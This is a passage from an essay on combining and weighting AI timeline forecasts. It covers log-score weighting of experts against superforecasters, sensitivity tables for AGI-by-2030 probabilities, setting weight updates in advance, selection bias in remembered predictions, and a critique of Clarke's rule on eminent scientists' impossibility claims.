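Averaging the probabilities first loses some information. The four separate ratios given earlier multiply to 65 to 1, but the averages give only 41 to 1. Both groups gave QuALITY by far their highest probability, so it dominates the averages, and its low ratio, the lowest of the four, pulls the result down. If the four results count as one event, the typical ratio (the geometric mean) is 2.8 to 1.

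The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of this combined ratio, so updating on reliability is the same as weighting by log score. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which becomes a weight of zero. Brier scores can't be converted into odds this way.

In 2022 the experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Equal weights give a forecast of 5%. Giving the experts 72% of the weight and the superforecasters 28% raises it to 0.72 × 9% + 0.28 × 1%, or about 7%. The table's rows for partial overlap use the earlier formula for correlated experts as a rule of thumb, treating the four events as 4 / (1 + 3*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is their correlation.

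| How the four results are related | Odds from the averages | Forecast | Odds from the separate figures | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One event | 2.5 to 1 | 6.7% | 2.8 to 1 | 6.9% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 3.0 to 1 | 7.0% | 3.4 to 1 | 7.2% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 4.4 to 1 | 7.5% | 5.3 to 1 | 7.7% |
| Independent | 41 to 1 | 8.8% | 65 to 1 | 8.9% |

The odds vary widely, but the forecast stays between 6.7% and 8.9%. No weighting of the two groups could raise it above 9%, because neither group's forecast was higher. This is a serious problem when both groups underestimate the speed of progress, as they did on all four AI outcomes.

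One solution is to add another view. Suppose a third forecaster would have given each of the four outcomes a 50% chance and gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance. If each group starts with a weight of 40% and this forecaster with 20%, and the four results count as one event, the forecaster's weight rises to 42% and the combined forecast rises to about 17%. That change is much larger than any in the table. But nobody in this example made those forecasts in 2022, and it is easy to invent a view that would have predicted the past. Anyone who adds one should give it a low starting weight and explain where its new forecast comes from.

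These forecasts also date from 2022, and the people who made them have seen four years of AI progress since then. Where possible, a forecaster should apply the weights to current opinions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of June 2026, the median dates for AGI were 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Any weighting of the two would give a date within that three-year range, so the choice of weights makes little difference.

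### Deciding in advance what would change the weights

A forecaster who writes down how future results will change the weights can't easily explain those results away later. The odds in favour of the experts should rise from 2.5 to 1 to about 23 to 1 if Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, and fall only slightly, to about 2.3 to 1, if he doesn't.

In the 2026 panel, superforecasters expect faster progress than experts, the reverse of 2022. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert expects it by 2030. A forecaster should prefer the experts' later date if the experts did better in 2022 because they knew more about AI, but the superforecasters' earlier date if the experts did better only because they expected faster progress.

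The result could help show which explanation is right. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance of success by 2028. If the experts gave 30%, which is only a guess at their figure, success by then would favour the superforecasters by 1.7 to 1 and weaken the case for giving experts extra weight on AI.

### What track records can't settle

Good short-term forecasters may be no better than anyone else at forecasting the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their views on long-term risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so giving accurate participants more weight would hardly have changed the group's view of those risks. This doesn't show that accurate forecasters are bad at judging long-term risks, because nobody knows the right answers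 yet.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the underlying problem as slow feedback and a lack of good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that there is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters on AGI. That is true for AGI, but resolved benchmark questions provide some basis for weighting them on shorter-term forecasts. A sensible compromise is to favour the experts over superforecasters by about 2.5 to 1 on AI questions that resolve in the next few years, and to move towards equal weights for questions that resolve later.

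Successful predictions that people pick out afterwards deserve very little weight. If a thousand people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 31 will get all five right, and others will hear about those 31. The predictions someone makes after becoming known are the fairer test, as with Kokotajlo.

Vague predictions also deserve little weight. If "may happen" could mean any probability from 20% to 70%, its Brier score when the event happens could be anything from 0.64 to 0.09. A forecaster can score both ends of the range, and should leave the prediction out if the conclusion depends on which end is used.

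A forecaster's financial interest is a reason to check their record more carefully, but a poor reason to ignore it. Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors expect AI soon, and a sceptic may have a reputation or a newsletter that depends on doubt. Either interest weakens an unsupported opinion, because the person might have said the same thing whatever the evidence showed. The results of their past forecasts are harder to dismiss on those grounds. Under Todd's rule, "six months" from a company leader means six to 18 months, so a promise of something in two years becomes a forecast of two to six years. He derived the rule from only 18 months of fast progress, so it may be too generous in slower periods or over longer ones.

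Forecasters who change their minds are hard to score. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. A few months later, he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Good forecasters revise, but this also lets critics and admirers quote whichever date suits them. A fairer method is to score the forecast that stood on each day and take the average. Someone who gave an event 10% for 300 days and 90% for the last 65 days of the year would get a Brier score of 0.67 if it happened (lower is better), although their final forecast alone would score 0.01.

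A forecaster's old record can also understate their current accuracy if they have learned from it. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes that made his forecasts too slow, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Scoring the later forecasts separately would test this, once there are enough of them.

### Clarke's rule

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. In physics and mathematics, Clarke counted anyone over thirty as elderly.

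Clarke had good examples. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in the early 1900s that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for long-distance flight. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Armstrong and colleagues add a Boeing engineer who supposedly said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the ten-passenger Boeing 247.

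But these statements are famous because they were wrong. Suppose eminent scientists call a thousand things impossible and are right about 900 of them. If people remember half of the 100 mistakes and only 1% of the correct statements, they will remember 50 mistakes and nine successes. The scientists will seem to have been wrong about 85% of the time, when they were wrong 10% of the time. Every perpetual motion machine that fails is another success for the scientists who said it couldn't work, but nobody collects those stories. To test the rule fairly, researchers would need a list of such statements compiled before anyone knew which were right.

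The two halves of the rule are also not equally easy to test. A single working aeroplane refutes the claim that heavier-than-air flight is impossible, but failed attempts can't refute the claim that it is possible, because a later attempt might succeed. Scientists who call something possible will therefore almost never seem to be wrong. "A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" conjectured that machines could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and that claim has held up far better than the proposal's hopes for what one summer's work would achieve.

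Clarke's rule fits Dreyfus's verdict that digital computers could never handle natural language, although Dreyfus was an outsider rather than an eminent scientist in the field. A forecaster can reasonably be suspicious of a claim that something is impossible when it rests on a failure to imagine how the thing could work, and trust it more when it rests on a well-tested law such as the conservation of energy. The rule doesn't help a forecaster choose between an optimist who expects human-level AI in 2030 and a sceptic who says it won't arrive before 2050, since both call it possible.
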